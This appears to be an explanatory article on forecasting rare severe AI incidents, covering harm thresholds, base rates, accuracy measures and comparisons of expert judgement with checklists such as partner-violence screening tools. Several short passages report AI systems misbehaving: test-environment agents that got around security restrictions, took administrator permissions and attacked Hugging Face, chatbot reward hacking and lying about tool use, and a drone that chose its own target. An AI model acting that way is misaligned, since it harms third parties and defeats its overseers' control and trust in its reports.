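# Forecasting rare severe AI incidents: expert judgement versus structured risk models

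## What is being forecast, and who makes the forecast?

Forecasting rare severe AI incidents means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause large harm of a kind that has seldom or never happened. One example is whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked this question of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) and members of the public in a May and June 2026 survey, summarized in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance at 62%.

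Anyone who wants to use a forecast to write a law or price an insurance policy first has to know what counts as the forecast event, including how many deaths it takes, by what date, and what the AI must have done. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or estimates a risk, because the criteria influence which harms and methods get attention. Forecasters have chosen very different criteria.

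### Threshold, period and cause

A severe incident is an event in which an AI system causes large harm, but there is no agreed threshold for "large". *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous summaries of each other's. Its catastrophic level is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes a liability law for AI developers that would apply from 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

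The expert panel and the MIT study both use a damage threshold of $100 billion, but their death thresholds are very different. Dividing damage by deaths gives $2 billion per death in the panel's question, $100,000 in the MIT study and $10 million in the proposed law. The ratio only indicates whether an event is likely to reach the death or the damage threshold first, and presumably nobody intended it as the value of a life. An event is likely to meet the panel's definition through deaths, since a single airliner crash would be enough, and the MIT study's through damage.

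The forecasts also cover different periods. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published the wording of the Delphi question. Experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they do now. For 18 of 24 risks, they gave the catastrophic level more than 10%. The panel's 62% is higher, but it covers a longer period. A constant chance of 4% a year adds up to 62% over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, but only 18% over five years. The MIT figure also applies to each risk separately. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would exceed 85%. They overlap heavily, so the experts' answers imply a lower chance, but don't show how much lower.

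A forecaster also has to decide how long one event may last. On Manifold, a site where users bet on the answers to questions, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* limits the event to three days. The creator of another Manifold question lets deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars accumulate until they reach 1,000, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. A fleet that killed three people a week would fall far short of the threshold in the three-day question but would pass 1,000 deaths in less than seven years.

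Cause is the hardest of these to define. The three-day question requires AI to be the primary cause, roughly in the sense of being legally or morally at fault. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk in terms of events that AI causes or exacerbates, a much broader criterion. Another issue is whether benefits offset harms, and one MIT panelist quoted by PPC Land called the Delphi question severely flawed on this ground. If 200 graphic designers each lose a year's income of $50,000 to generative AI, the damage exceeds $1 million (it comes to $10 million), even if the rest of society gains.

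### Four levels of event

Forecasts of AI risk cover events ranging from a bad chatbot reply to the death of a tenth of humanity. Data on outcomes quickly become scarce as severity increases.

Unwanted model behaviour is the smallest and most frequent kind of event being forecast, and developers can count it per 100,000 conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four of the company's model releases. For the model GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and had another OpenAI model grade the last reply in each conversation. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training by a shortcut). They predicted 1.7 cases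 per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, a gap too large to be chance, so they could tell that the forecast was wrong.

Real breaches by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) are much rarer, with a handful in 2026. In July, agents from an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source machine learning, after some 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to a Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live. Investigators can study how such a breach unfolds, but so few cases give only a very rough idea of how often to expect one.

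Either zero or one harm event has met the panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, depending on how one interprets a single missile strike.

Finally, there are catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about AI-related catastrophes of this size. Their median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. There are no outcomes to score these answers against, so forecasts of 2% and 10% will look equally accurate as long as no such catastrophe happens.

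### Has any event met the panel's threshold?

By December 2026 one candidate had caused far more than 50 deaths, but its cause was in dispute. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 dead, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, from UN and Iranian officials. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps rank targets. Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, a model by the AI developer Anthropic, for the ranking.

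The fullest public account of what went wrong is The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which retells Bloomberg's reporting on a Pentagon investigation. The military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Planners then had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets, and no human review corrected the old classification.

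Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame for the deaths in the Iran school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports for Semafor that former military officials and others blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built up over decades. Crootof (2026) also blames people in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault. However, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, and *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI amplifies existing human failures even where it did not create the faulty intelligence. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

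Whether Minab counts therefore depends on the causal wording. If AI must be the primary cause, Minab does not count on most of these accounts. If the test is whether the strike would have happened without AI, the answer is unclear, because the record was wrong anyway, but planners without Maven might not have attempted 1,000 targets in a day. If it is enough that AI made things worse, Minab probably counts. The expert panel gave its 62% about three months after the strike. Anyone who thought Minab had already settled the question would have answered close to 100%, so the median expert either did not regard it as AI-driven or took the question to cover only later events.

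Other candidates are weaker. ABP Live describes an autonomous drone in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region that chose its own target and killed three people. AI's role there is much clearer, but the toll is far below 50. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, air travel and government agencies. UNN's *Artificial intelligence may have indirectly triggered a series of large-scale IT outages* repeats a report that companies may have caused some of them by rushing to install fixes for weaknesses that AI tools had found. If so, AI contributed indirectly, through the companies' decision to rush, and UNN gives no figure for the losses. No event, then, had met the threshold beyond dispute.

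This uncertainty also affects the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined group of cases over a defined period. If Minab counts, there has been one event worldwide in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If that rate stays constant, the chance of another by 2050 is 1 − e⁻⁶, or 99.8%. Without Minab there have been no events, so dividing events by years gives a rate of zero, and hardly anyone believes either result.

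Larger collections of incidents do not solve the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, had reached entry 1697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Archives like this mix incidents of very different severity, and calculating a base rate from a count of reports also requires knowing how many AI systems people were using and how often.

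### Four sources of forecasts

Because the record is so thin, the probability has to come from another source. The most familiar is expert judgement, in which a person who knows the field states a probability without using a fixed rule to combine the evidence. The 62% was produced this way. The panel that gave it had 339 members from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and each member could weigh the evidence as they saw fit.

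A screening instrument is a fixed list of questions or tests whose results the user combines by a set rule to sort cases by risk. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" work in much the same way. They are real user prompts that drew bad behaviour from earlier models. The company runs them on a new model, and an evaluator can compare the scores to judge whether the new model will misbehave more or less than its predecessor. These scores rank models, but they are not probabilities of harm. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about tests of dangerous capabilities. They regard the scores as inputs to a risk estimate, because the scores leave out who would attack, what the target would be, and how the harm would occur.

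A structured risk model is meant to supply those missing parts. It splits the path to harm into steps, estimates each step, and combines the estimates into a probability or an expected loss. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, call the two halves of the work scenario building and risk estimation; the published AI examples that they found mostly cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A toy version with invented numbers, picked to land on the panel's answer, shows the mechanics. Suppose that 40 groups a year try to disable a power grid or a hospital network, that each succeeds with a probability of 5%, and that one success in 50 kills at least 50 people. Then

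40 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.04 events a year,

which over 24 years makes a 62% chance of at least one. If AI raises each group's chance of success to 10%, the yearly figure doubles and the chance by 2050 rises to about 85%.

The 5% would usually come from experts. Touzet and colleagues list structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and their uncertainty from experts, among the standard techniques. Structured models and expert panels therefore both rest largely on opinion, but they combine the opinions differently. A panelist who answers 62% may or may not have gone through steps like those above, and an outsider cannot tell. With the model, a critic can accept the 40 groups, reject the 5% and recompute.

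Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a risk model is only safe if the modeller has allowed for dependence between the steps. At Minab, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, but they were working from the same wrong classification. The chance that all five would miss the error could therefore be close to the chance that a single reviewer would. If five reviewers each missed one error in ten independently, all five would miss the same error only once in 100,000 times. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

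The remaining forecasts come from people with a direct stake, either because they could be harmed or because they build the system. A developer's risk estimate for its own system is a self-assessment, such as the forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues made from inside OpenAI. The members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, whose median answer to the 50-death question was 35%, only loosely represent the people exposed, because most of them would never be near such an event. A hospital that estimates its own chance of a crippling cyberattack would be a better example.

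The developer can test the model and has a commercial interest in a low estimate of the risk. Those exposed to an incident bear the loss and know their own defences, but often cannot examine the system. The Future of Life Institute says that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test the underlying model. Sometimes the developer is also exposed. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ABP Live reports that those agents had got around OpenAI's security restrictions and obtained administrator-level permissions in May, some weeks before anyone outside the company suffered damage.

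## How can a forecast of a rare event be checked?

The expert panel's median answer was a 62% chance that an event will meet the panel's threshold by the end of 2050. Even if that is right, there is a 38% chance that no such event will happen, so we could learn little from either outcome about whether 62% was a good forecast. Checking a forecaster requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a measure of how well the forecasts match those outcomes. Psychologists, doctors and statisticians have several such measures, but each has weaknesses when the event is rare.

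### Measures of accuracy

A Hong Kong screening tool for partner violence is a convenient example because its developer published all the hits and errors. Chan (2012), in *Predicting the Risk of Intimate Partner Violence*, built the tool from interviews with a randomly chosen half of a sample of 2,708 married or cohabiting women. It combines five factors: jealousy, conflict with in-laws, a history of sexual abuse, stressful living conditions and distress in the relationship. A formula turns the answers into a probability, and the tool flags any woman whose probability is above 6.5%. Chan then tested the tool on the other half.

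Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that a test flags. In the second half of the sample, the tool flagged 74.0% of the women who had suffered physical or sexual violence. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test leaves unflagged, which was 68.3%. In principle, both figures stay the same if violence becomes rarer. To know how likely it is that a flagged woman is a victim, a social worker needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the event happens. This was 16.3% in a group where 7.7% of the women were victims, and it would be lower in a group with a smaller share of victims.

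Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. A cut-off below 6.5% would catch more victims but wrongly flag more women. The AUC covers every possible cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Chan's tool had an AUC of 0.75.

The AUC only measures ranking. Dividing every probability by ten would leave it unchanged, and so would making the target event a hundred times rarer, as long as victims and non-victims still scored as before. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) calls the underlying curve generally inappropriate for rare events, because it gives correct predictions of non-events the same weight as correct predictions of events. The paper recommends using the area under a plot of positive predictive value against sensitivity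 instead. In one of its examples, most of the ordinary AUC came from a stretch of the curve that rested on fewer than ten cases. With a single event among 1,000 cases, the AUC is the share of the other 999 that scored lower, so random scores would have a 10% chance of producing an AUC of 0.9 or better.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events, about one of them should happen. But even if the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, and if it is 2%, there is still a 13% chance. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who gave every woman in the Hong Kong sample a 7.7% chance of being a victim would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide whom to contact.

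Poor calibration can come from the statistical method as well as from the forecaster. Statisticians often use a correction called Firth's logistic regression when the data contain few events. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) reports simulations in which the method's average predicted probability differed from the observed event rate by 19.4% in relative terms. Ordinary logistic regression matches the observed rate by construction.

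The last two measures, the Brier score and the log score, reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, while forecasts of 0% and 2% both have an expected score of 0.0100. The correct forecast scores only 0.0001 better than either error, and the Brier score penalises calling the event impossible no more than doubling its probability.

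The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs, which is a strong reason not to rule anything out. The drawback is that one event can decide a comparison between forecasters. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0.01% scores 9.2 and a forecast of 1% scores 4.6. Each time it does not occur, the lower forecast scores better by only about 0.01, so it takes about 460 cases without the event to make up for one in which it occurs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a similar logarithmic measure at OpenAI to score predicted rates of chatbot misbehaviour, because it allows for sampling noise when the behaviour is rare.

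### The base-rate argument

The classic warning about tests for uncommon conditions comes from clinical psychology. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They complained that reports on clinical tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not tell whether the tests met this standard. Rosen had already discussed the problem using suicide as the example, and Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* extends the point to any infrequent event.

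Chan's tool falls far short of the standard. It correctly classified 68.7% of the women in the second half, whereas declaring every woman safe without using the questionnaire would have been correct for 92.3%.

A little algebra shows what a test would need. Let P be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The test is right in a share Ps + (1 − P)c of all cases, while declaring everyone safe is right in a share 1 − P. The test therefore wins only if

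Ps > (1 − P)(1 − c).

The left side is the share of people the test flags correctly and the right side is the share it flags incorrectly, so the test does better than flagging no one only if more than half of its flags are correct. (*Bayes' Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) gives the proofs that Meehl and Rosen only alluded to.) With a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 68.3%, Chan's tool would meet this condition only in a population where about 30% of women or more were victims. For an event that happens to one person in 1,000, a test with the same sensitivity would have to flag fewer than one in 1,350 of the people who are not at risk.

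*Predictive validities* (2009) finds the same problem in college admissions when success is very common rather than rare. As the share of applicants who would succeed approaches 100%, admitting everyone eventually produces more correct decisions than using any fallible entrance test.

Meehl and Rosen's standard counts a missed victim and a needless follow-up call as equally bad, which hardly anyone would accept for partner violence, so a tool can fail it and still be worth using. But the base rate also determines how many false alarms there are, whatever one thinks of their cost. In Chan's survey, 4.6% of the women reported physical violence in the preceding year. Suppose that the tool had the same sensitivity and specificity for physical violence alone as it had for physical and sexual violence together. Out of 1,000 women, 46 would be victims and 954 would not:

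46 × 0.740 ≈ 34 correct flags

954 × 0.317 ≈ 302 false alarms

About 10% of the flags would be right. If the base rate were 0.1%, the tool would flag 74 victims and nearly 31,700 non-victims in every 100,000 women. About 0.2% of the flags would then be right, even if the questions and the women's answers were just as good as before.

People often confuse the share of real cases a test catches (its sensitivity) with the share of its alarms that are right. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw that their colleagues tended to make this mistake. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that surgeons given clinical scenarios still neglect base rates to varying degrees. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before a scan that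 is 85% sensitive and 75% specific. A positive scan raises the chance to only about 15%. Someone could just as easily assume that a test that catches 90% of dangerous AI models gives alarms that are right 90% of the time.

When a condition is very rare and the test for it is new, there can be too little data to usefully estimate the test's positive predictive value, the chance that a positive result is correct. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback consider a test that has never given a false positive. If 300 healthy people have all tested negative, the true false-positive rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1%. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, the positive predictive value of a test that never misses a case could then be anywhere from 1% to 100%. An evaluator with a new test for a rare kind of dangerous AI model would face much the same uncertainty after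 the first alarm.

The Hong Kong figures are also limited because Chan measured violence in the year before the interview, not afterwards. Any violence had already happened when the women described the distress in their relationships, and it may have caused some of that distress. The results are therefore good evidence that the tool can recognise recent victims, but weaker evidence that it can predict who will become one. They also rely on the women remembering and reporting the violence.

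### How many cases does a comparison take?

Suppose that the true chance of an event is 1% in each trial, that one forecaster says 1%, and that another says 2%. After each trial, one can update the odds that the first forecaster is the better one. A trial without an event multiplies these odds by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A trial with an event halves them, because the second forecaster thought the event twice as likely. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows in each trial by

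0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) ≈ 0.00312.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.00312 gives about 960 independent trials before the expected evidence favours the correct forecast by 20 to 1. The first forecaster gains a little support from each of some 950 trials without an event, but loses most of that gain in about ten events. Even 960 trials are enough only on average, because in roughly one such series out of ten, 14 or more events happen by chance and the evidence favours the 2% forecast.

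A hospital can collect 960 operations fairly quickly, but for AI incidents that could affect the whole world, the natural trial is a year. If the panel's rate of about 4% a year is correct, it would take about 380 years to favour it over 2% a year by 20 to 1. Bigger disagreements take less time to settle. If the truth is 1%, about 42 years are enough to favour a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast by the same margin, but that is still too long for anyone who has to write a law now. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same, although AI systems are expected to change over that time.

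### When the event has never happened

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). For example, a surgeon who has done 300 operations with no deaths can say with 95% confidence that the risk of death is no higher than about 1%.

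The 3 comes from finding the highest probability per trial, p, at which n trials without an event would still have at least a 5% chance. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, where −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same reasoning to chatbots. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

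A short record provides very little evidence, however. If the Minab strike does not count, no event has met the panel's threshold in about four years. By the same method, this is compatible with any rate up to 0.75 events a year, or a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. The record therefore fits both the panel's 4% a year and a rate ten times as high.

Using the upper limit as the best estimate is also a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several such limits compounds the overestimate. Suppose an attack needs three independent steps, each of which has failed in 300 out of 300 attempts. Multiplying the three upper limits of 1% gives a chance of one in a million. If we instead assume at the outset that every success rate is equally likely, the expected rate for each step after 300 failures is 1/302, and the product is about one in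 28 million. A structured risk model with a dozen steps would exaggerate the risk far more if its builder used the upper limit for each one.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The paper recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what one already knows about the rate before counting any trials, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation. It also notes that priors intended to contain no information can give different estimates. After 300 trials without an event, treating every rate as equally likely gives an estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%. The two estimates would be nearly identical after thousands of observed events, but with none they differ by a factor of two, so the result still depends on experts'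 opinions about the rate, through the prior. This is unavoidable, but writing the prior down at least lets critics see the opinion and try a different one.

### Proxies, pooling and back-tests

Severe incidents are too rare for researchers to score forecasts of them directly, so one approach is to score forecasts of a proxy outcome, a milder or more frequent event. For example, a forecaster who can predict how often AI agents break out of test environments might also be good at predicting how often they damage a power grid. This assumes that skill at forecasting the common event carries over to the rare one, or that the ratio between their rates is stable.

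Sheahan and Carroll could test an assumption of this kind because they could measure both the predicted and the real rates of misbehaviour. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate in OpenAI's real traffic. The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, a fairly small error for rates that range over four orders of magnitude. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so the proxy was least accurate for the kind of use that had changed most. Severe incidents may well come from such new uses, for which nobody has a real rate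 to compare with the forecast.

Pooling means scoring forecasts of many different rare events together. Nobody can wait for 960 years of AI history, but a forecaster can give a 1% chance to each of 960 separate events in medicine, finance, aviation and politics, and have the answers within a year. This works if she is about equally good in every field and the events are independent. If her accuracy varies, the average can hide large errors. For example, if half of the events really had a 0.5% chance and the other half 1.5%, she would look perfectly calibrated at 1%, even though she had overestimated the first half by a factor of two. If the AI events were all in the second half, she would have underestimated them despite her good record. If the events are not independent, a hundred questions about cyberattacks may all depend on one software flaw and provide little more evidence than a single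 question.

In a back-test, the forecaster uses only data from before some past date, predicts what came next, and compares the prediction with the known outcome. This avoids waiting for new events, but it assumes that the process behind the past events will continue. It also requires that the outcome has not leaked into the forecast. A language model trained on reports of an accident can "predict" it without any skill, and a statistician can let the outcome leak in by trying several models and keeping the one that best fits the test years.

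### Incident databases

AI incident databases are a possible source of base rates. The AI Incident Database has one entry per incident, however many news reports describe it, but it includes only incidents that people noticed and published.

The yearly count can therefore change even if the number of harmful events does not. It rose from 98 incidents in 2022 to 149 in 2023 and 215 in 2024. Part of this rise may reflect more harm, but journalists were also paying more attention to AI. If the share of incidents that reached the press had doubled over that period, that alone would account for most of the increase. Delays have the opposite effect, because many incidents enter the database months later and the count for the latest year is always too low at first. New laws can also distort the trend, since a duty to report incidents could raise the count in the same year that it made AI systems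 safer.

Even an accurate count of incidents has to be compared with how much AI is used. If incidents double while use grows tenfold, the risk per use falls by 80%. An insurer of a single hospital needs to know that risk per use. A government planning for emergencies may care more about the total number of incidents.

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon built a statistical model from these counts to predict the number of incidents a year ahead. They back-tested it by predicting each year's count using only data from earlier years. They compared its predictions with those of a simple rule that took the average of the previous three years and scaled it by recent growth.

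| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's prediction | Simple rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | within about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The model's forecasts were off by an average of 15.7 incidents a year, against 26.4 for the simple rule. The model's whole advantage comes from 2024, and the simple rule was closer in the other two years. The model also predicted too few incidents in all three years. With only three test years, it is hard to say whether the model is better or just suited the jump in 2024.

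The team's 90% prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true count nine times out of ten, are even harder to judge. All three counts fell within them, but the team had adjusted the intervals' width using those same three years, and slightly narrower intervals would have missed the 2023 count. Even without this adjustment, three hits out of three would be weak evidence, because intervals that contain the true count only 60% of the time would still contain all three counts more than a fifth of the time.

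The model's median forecast for 2030 is 1,902 incidents, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team described this as a 6- to 11-fold increase from a starting count of 215. The increase is only about 4- to 8-fold when measured from the model's own 2025 median of 302. This difference may matter to someone who has to staff a reporting office, but it matters less for estimating the chance of a severe incident than the fraction of entries that are severe, which the model does not estimate.

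The archive does little to constrain that fraction. If none of the first 1,697 entries had met the panel's threshold, the rule of three would put the upper limit for the share of severe entries at 3/1,697, or about 0.18%. If the archive did gain 1,902 entries in 2030, that limit would still allow more than three severe incidents that year. The calculation also assumes that future entries resemble past ones, which is doubtful if AI agents are starting to do things that earlier systems could not.

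### When a warning prevents the event

All of these checks compare a forecast with what happened, but people forecast harm in order to change what happens. Chan suggests that following women over time would avoid the problems of memory, but adds that researchers would first have to decide whether to intervene in the cases the tool predicts. Helping the women may spoil the test, but without help the researchers would be watching violence they expected.

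The earlier example shows how much an intervention can distort the results. Among 1,000 women with a base rate of 4.6%, the tool flags 336, including 34 of the 46 future victims, assuming that it predicts violence as well as it recognises it. Now suppose that social workers visit every flagged woman and prevent half of the violence. Only 17 of the flagged women become victims, so the positive predictive value appears to fall from 10% to 5%. The 12 missed women still become victims, so the sensitivity appears to fall from 74% to 59%. If the visits prevented all of the violence among flagged women, both figures would be zero, and an evaluator who looked only at outcomes would scrap the tool even though it had helped to protect 34 women.

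Back-tests are also affected, because the historical record leaves out harms that earlier warnings prevented. A model trained on that record will underestimate dangers that people already guard against well. Its forecasts may be accurate while the precautions stay in place, but much too low if someone uses them to argue that the precautions are unnecessary.

Researchers can separate the two effects if some warnings lead to no action for reasons unrelated to the risk. If an ethics committee allowed it, they could visit a randomly chosen half of the flagged women and compare the two halves. Forecasters can also give two probabilities in advance, one if people act on the warning and one if they don't, although only one of them can be compared with an outcome. Sometimes an investigation helps, for example by finding that a new safeguard stopped an attack already under way.

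A forecast of a severe AI incident can rarely be checked against a comparison group. If a developer withholds a model because an outside forecaster gave it a 10% chance of causing 50 deaths, and no deaths follow, neither the forecaster nor a critic who calls the warning a false alarm can prove they were right.

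## Do screening checklists beat expert judgement and the judgement of people at risk?

Severe AI incidents are too rare to show whether a checklist forecasts them better than an expert does. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared the two on more common events, such as relapses, reoffending and success at college. Research on partner violence is especially useful because it also includes forecasts by the women at risk.

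### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, co-author of the 1955 warning about base rates, started the debate a year earlier with the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. It reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, and clinicians clearly did better in at most one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the two methods by how they combine information. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference, while in the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Both methods can use the same facts. For example, a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is hostile can go into an equation as a number, so the impression isn't worthless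 even if the equation predicts better than the psychiatrist.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, so if clinicians were right in 60 cases out of 100, a formula would be right in about 66. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half of the studies, the two were about equally accurate.

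A tie is still a fairly good result for the formula, because it takes little effort to use and anyone can check its working. But the average covers many different tasks, most of which had enough known outcomes for a statistician to build a formula.

### Why fixed rules gain, and when they lose

One advantage of a fixed rule is that it gives the same answer to the same facts. Suppose that a formula's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A doctor uses the same factors and on average gives them the same weights, but her judgement varies from day to day. If the variance of this random error is half the variance of the formula's scores, her correlation with the outcome is

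0.40 × √(1/1.5) ≈ 0.33.

She knows everything that the formula does and loses accuracy only through inconsistency.

A checklist's weights can also be better than a clinician's. A statistician can set the weight for threats by estimating from past cases how much more often violence follows when a man has made them. A clinician may remember one dreadful case in which threats came before a murder, and often never learns what happened to patients who stopped coming.

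Judgement beats a fixed rule when a rare fact decides the case and the rule does not include it. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts may see such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of its predictions. In one of those cases, the expert has correctly spotted a decisive fact. In the other nine, the formula would have been right about seven times. The expert therefore gets about three of the ten right instead of seven, and the total falls from 80 to about 76.

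Rules can also fail in a new population, because a factor that predicts violence in one country may not predict it in another. Researchers who took an American questionnaire to rural India could see this.

### The Danger Assessment

The Danger Assessment is a questionnaire that the nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed to help women judge whether a partner might kill or seriously injure them. Most of its yes-or-no questions are about the partner's behaviour, such as whether he is violently jealous or has choked her. Some answers count for more than others, and the total score puts the woman in one of four danger bands: variable (below 8 points), increased (8 to 13), severe (14 to 17) or extreme (18 or more). Each band has its own safety plan.

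*Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides perpetrated by partners* (Sabri, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Danger Assessment for India. The researchers recruited 150 women in villages in the Aligarh district who had been abused by a partner or in-laws in the past year. Each woman answered 22 questions from existing versions of the Danger Assessment and 32 new ones drawn from interviews with survivors and newspaper reports of killings and suicides. Three months later, the researchers asked whether her husband or partner had since choked her or attacked her with a knife or other weapon. Fifty-eight women (39%) said he had. No woman dropped out. Because the women answered the risk questions before this violence occurred, the study can test whether their answers predicted it, which Chan's Hong Kong survey could not do.

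To set the weights, Sabri and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each question, which is the rate of severe violence among women who answered yes divided by the rate among those who answered no. They dropped questions with a relative risk below 1.33. The remaining questions received 1 point for a relative risk up to 1.79, 2 points up to 2.79, 3 points up to 3.79 and 4 points above that. The final form has 26 questions and a maximum of 64 points. A woman whose partner has beaten her during pregnancy (4), is constantly jealous (3) and has threatened to kill her (1) scores 8 points on those three questions.

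They made one exception, giving choking 3 points instead of the 2 it had scored, because other studies had linked it to killings of women. This was sensible enough, and it shows how expert judgement gets into a fixed rule.

At the start of the study, the researchers also asked each woman to rate from 0 to 10 how likely her partner or in-laws were to physically hurt her in the near future. The table compares how well these ratings and the questionnaire ranked the women by risk, measured by the AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last column adjusts for education, age and age at marriage.

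| Forecast of severe partner violence | AUC (95% interval) | Adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Indian form, weighted | 0.803 (0.73 to 0.87) | 0.815 |
| Original Danger Assessment | 0.741 (0.66 to 0.82) | 0.766 |
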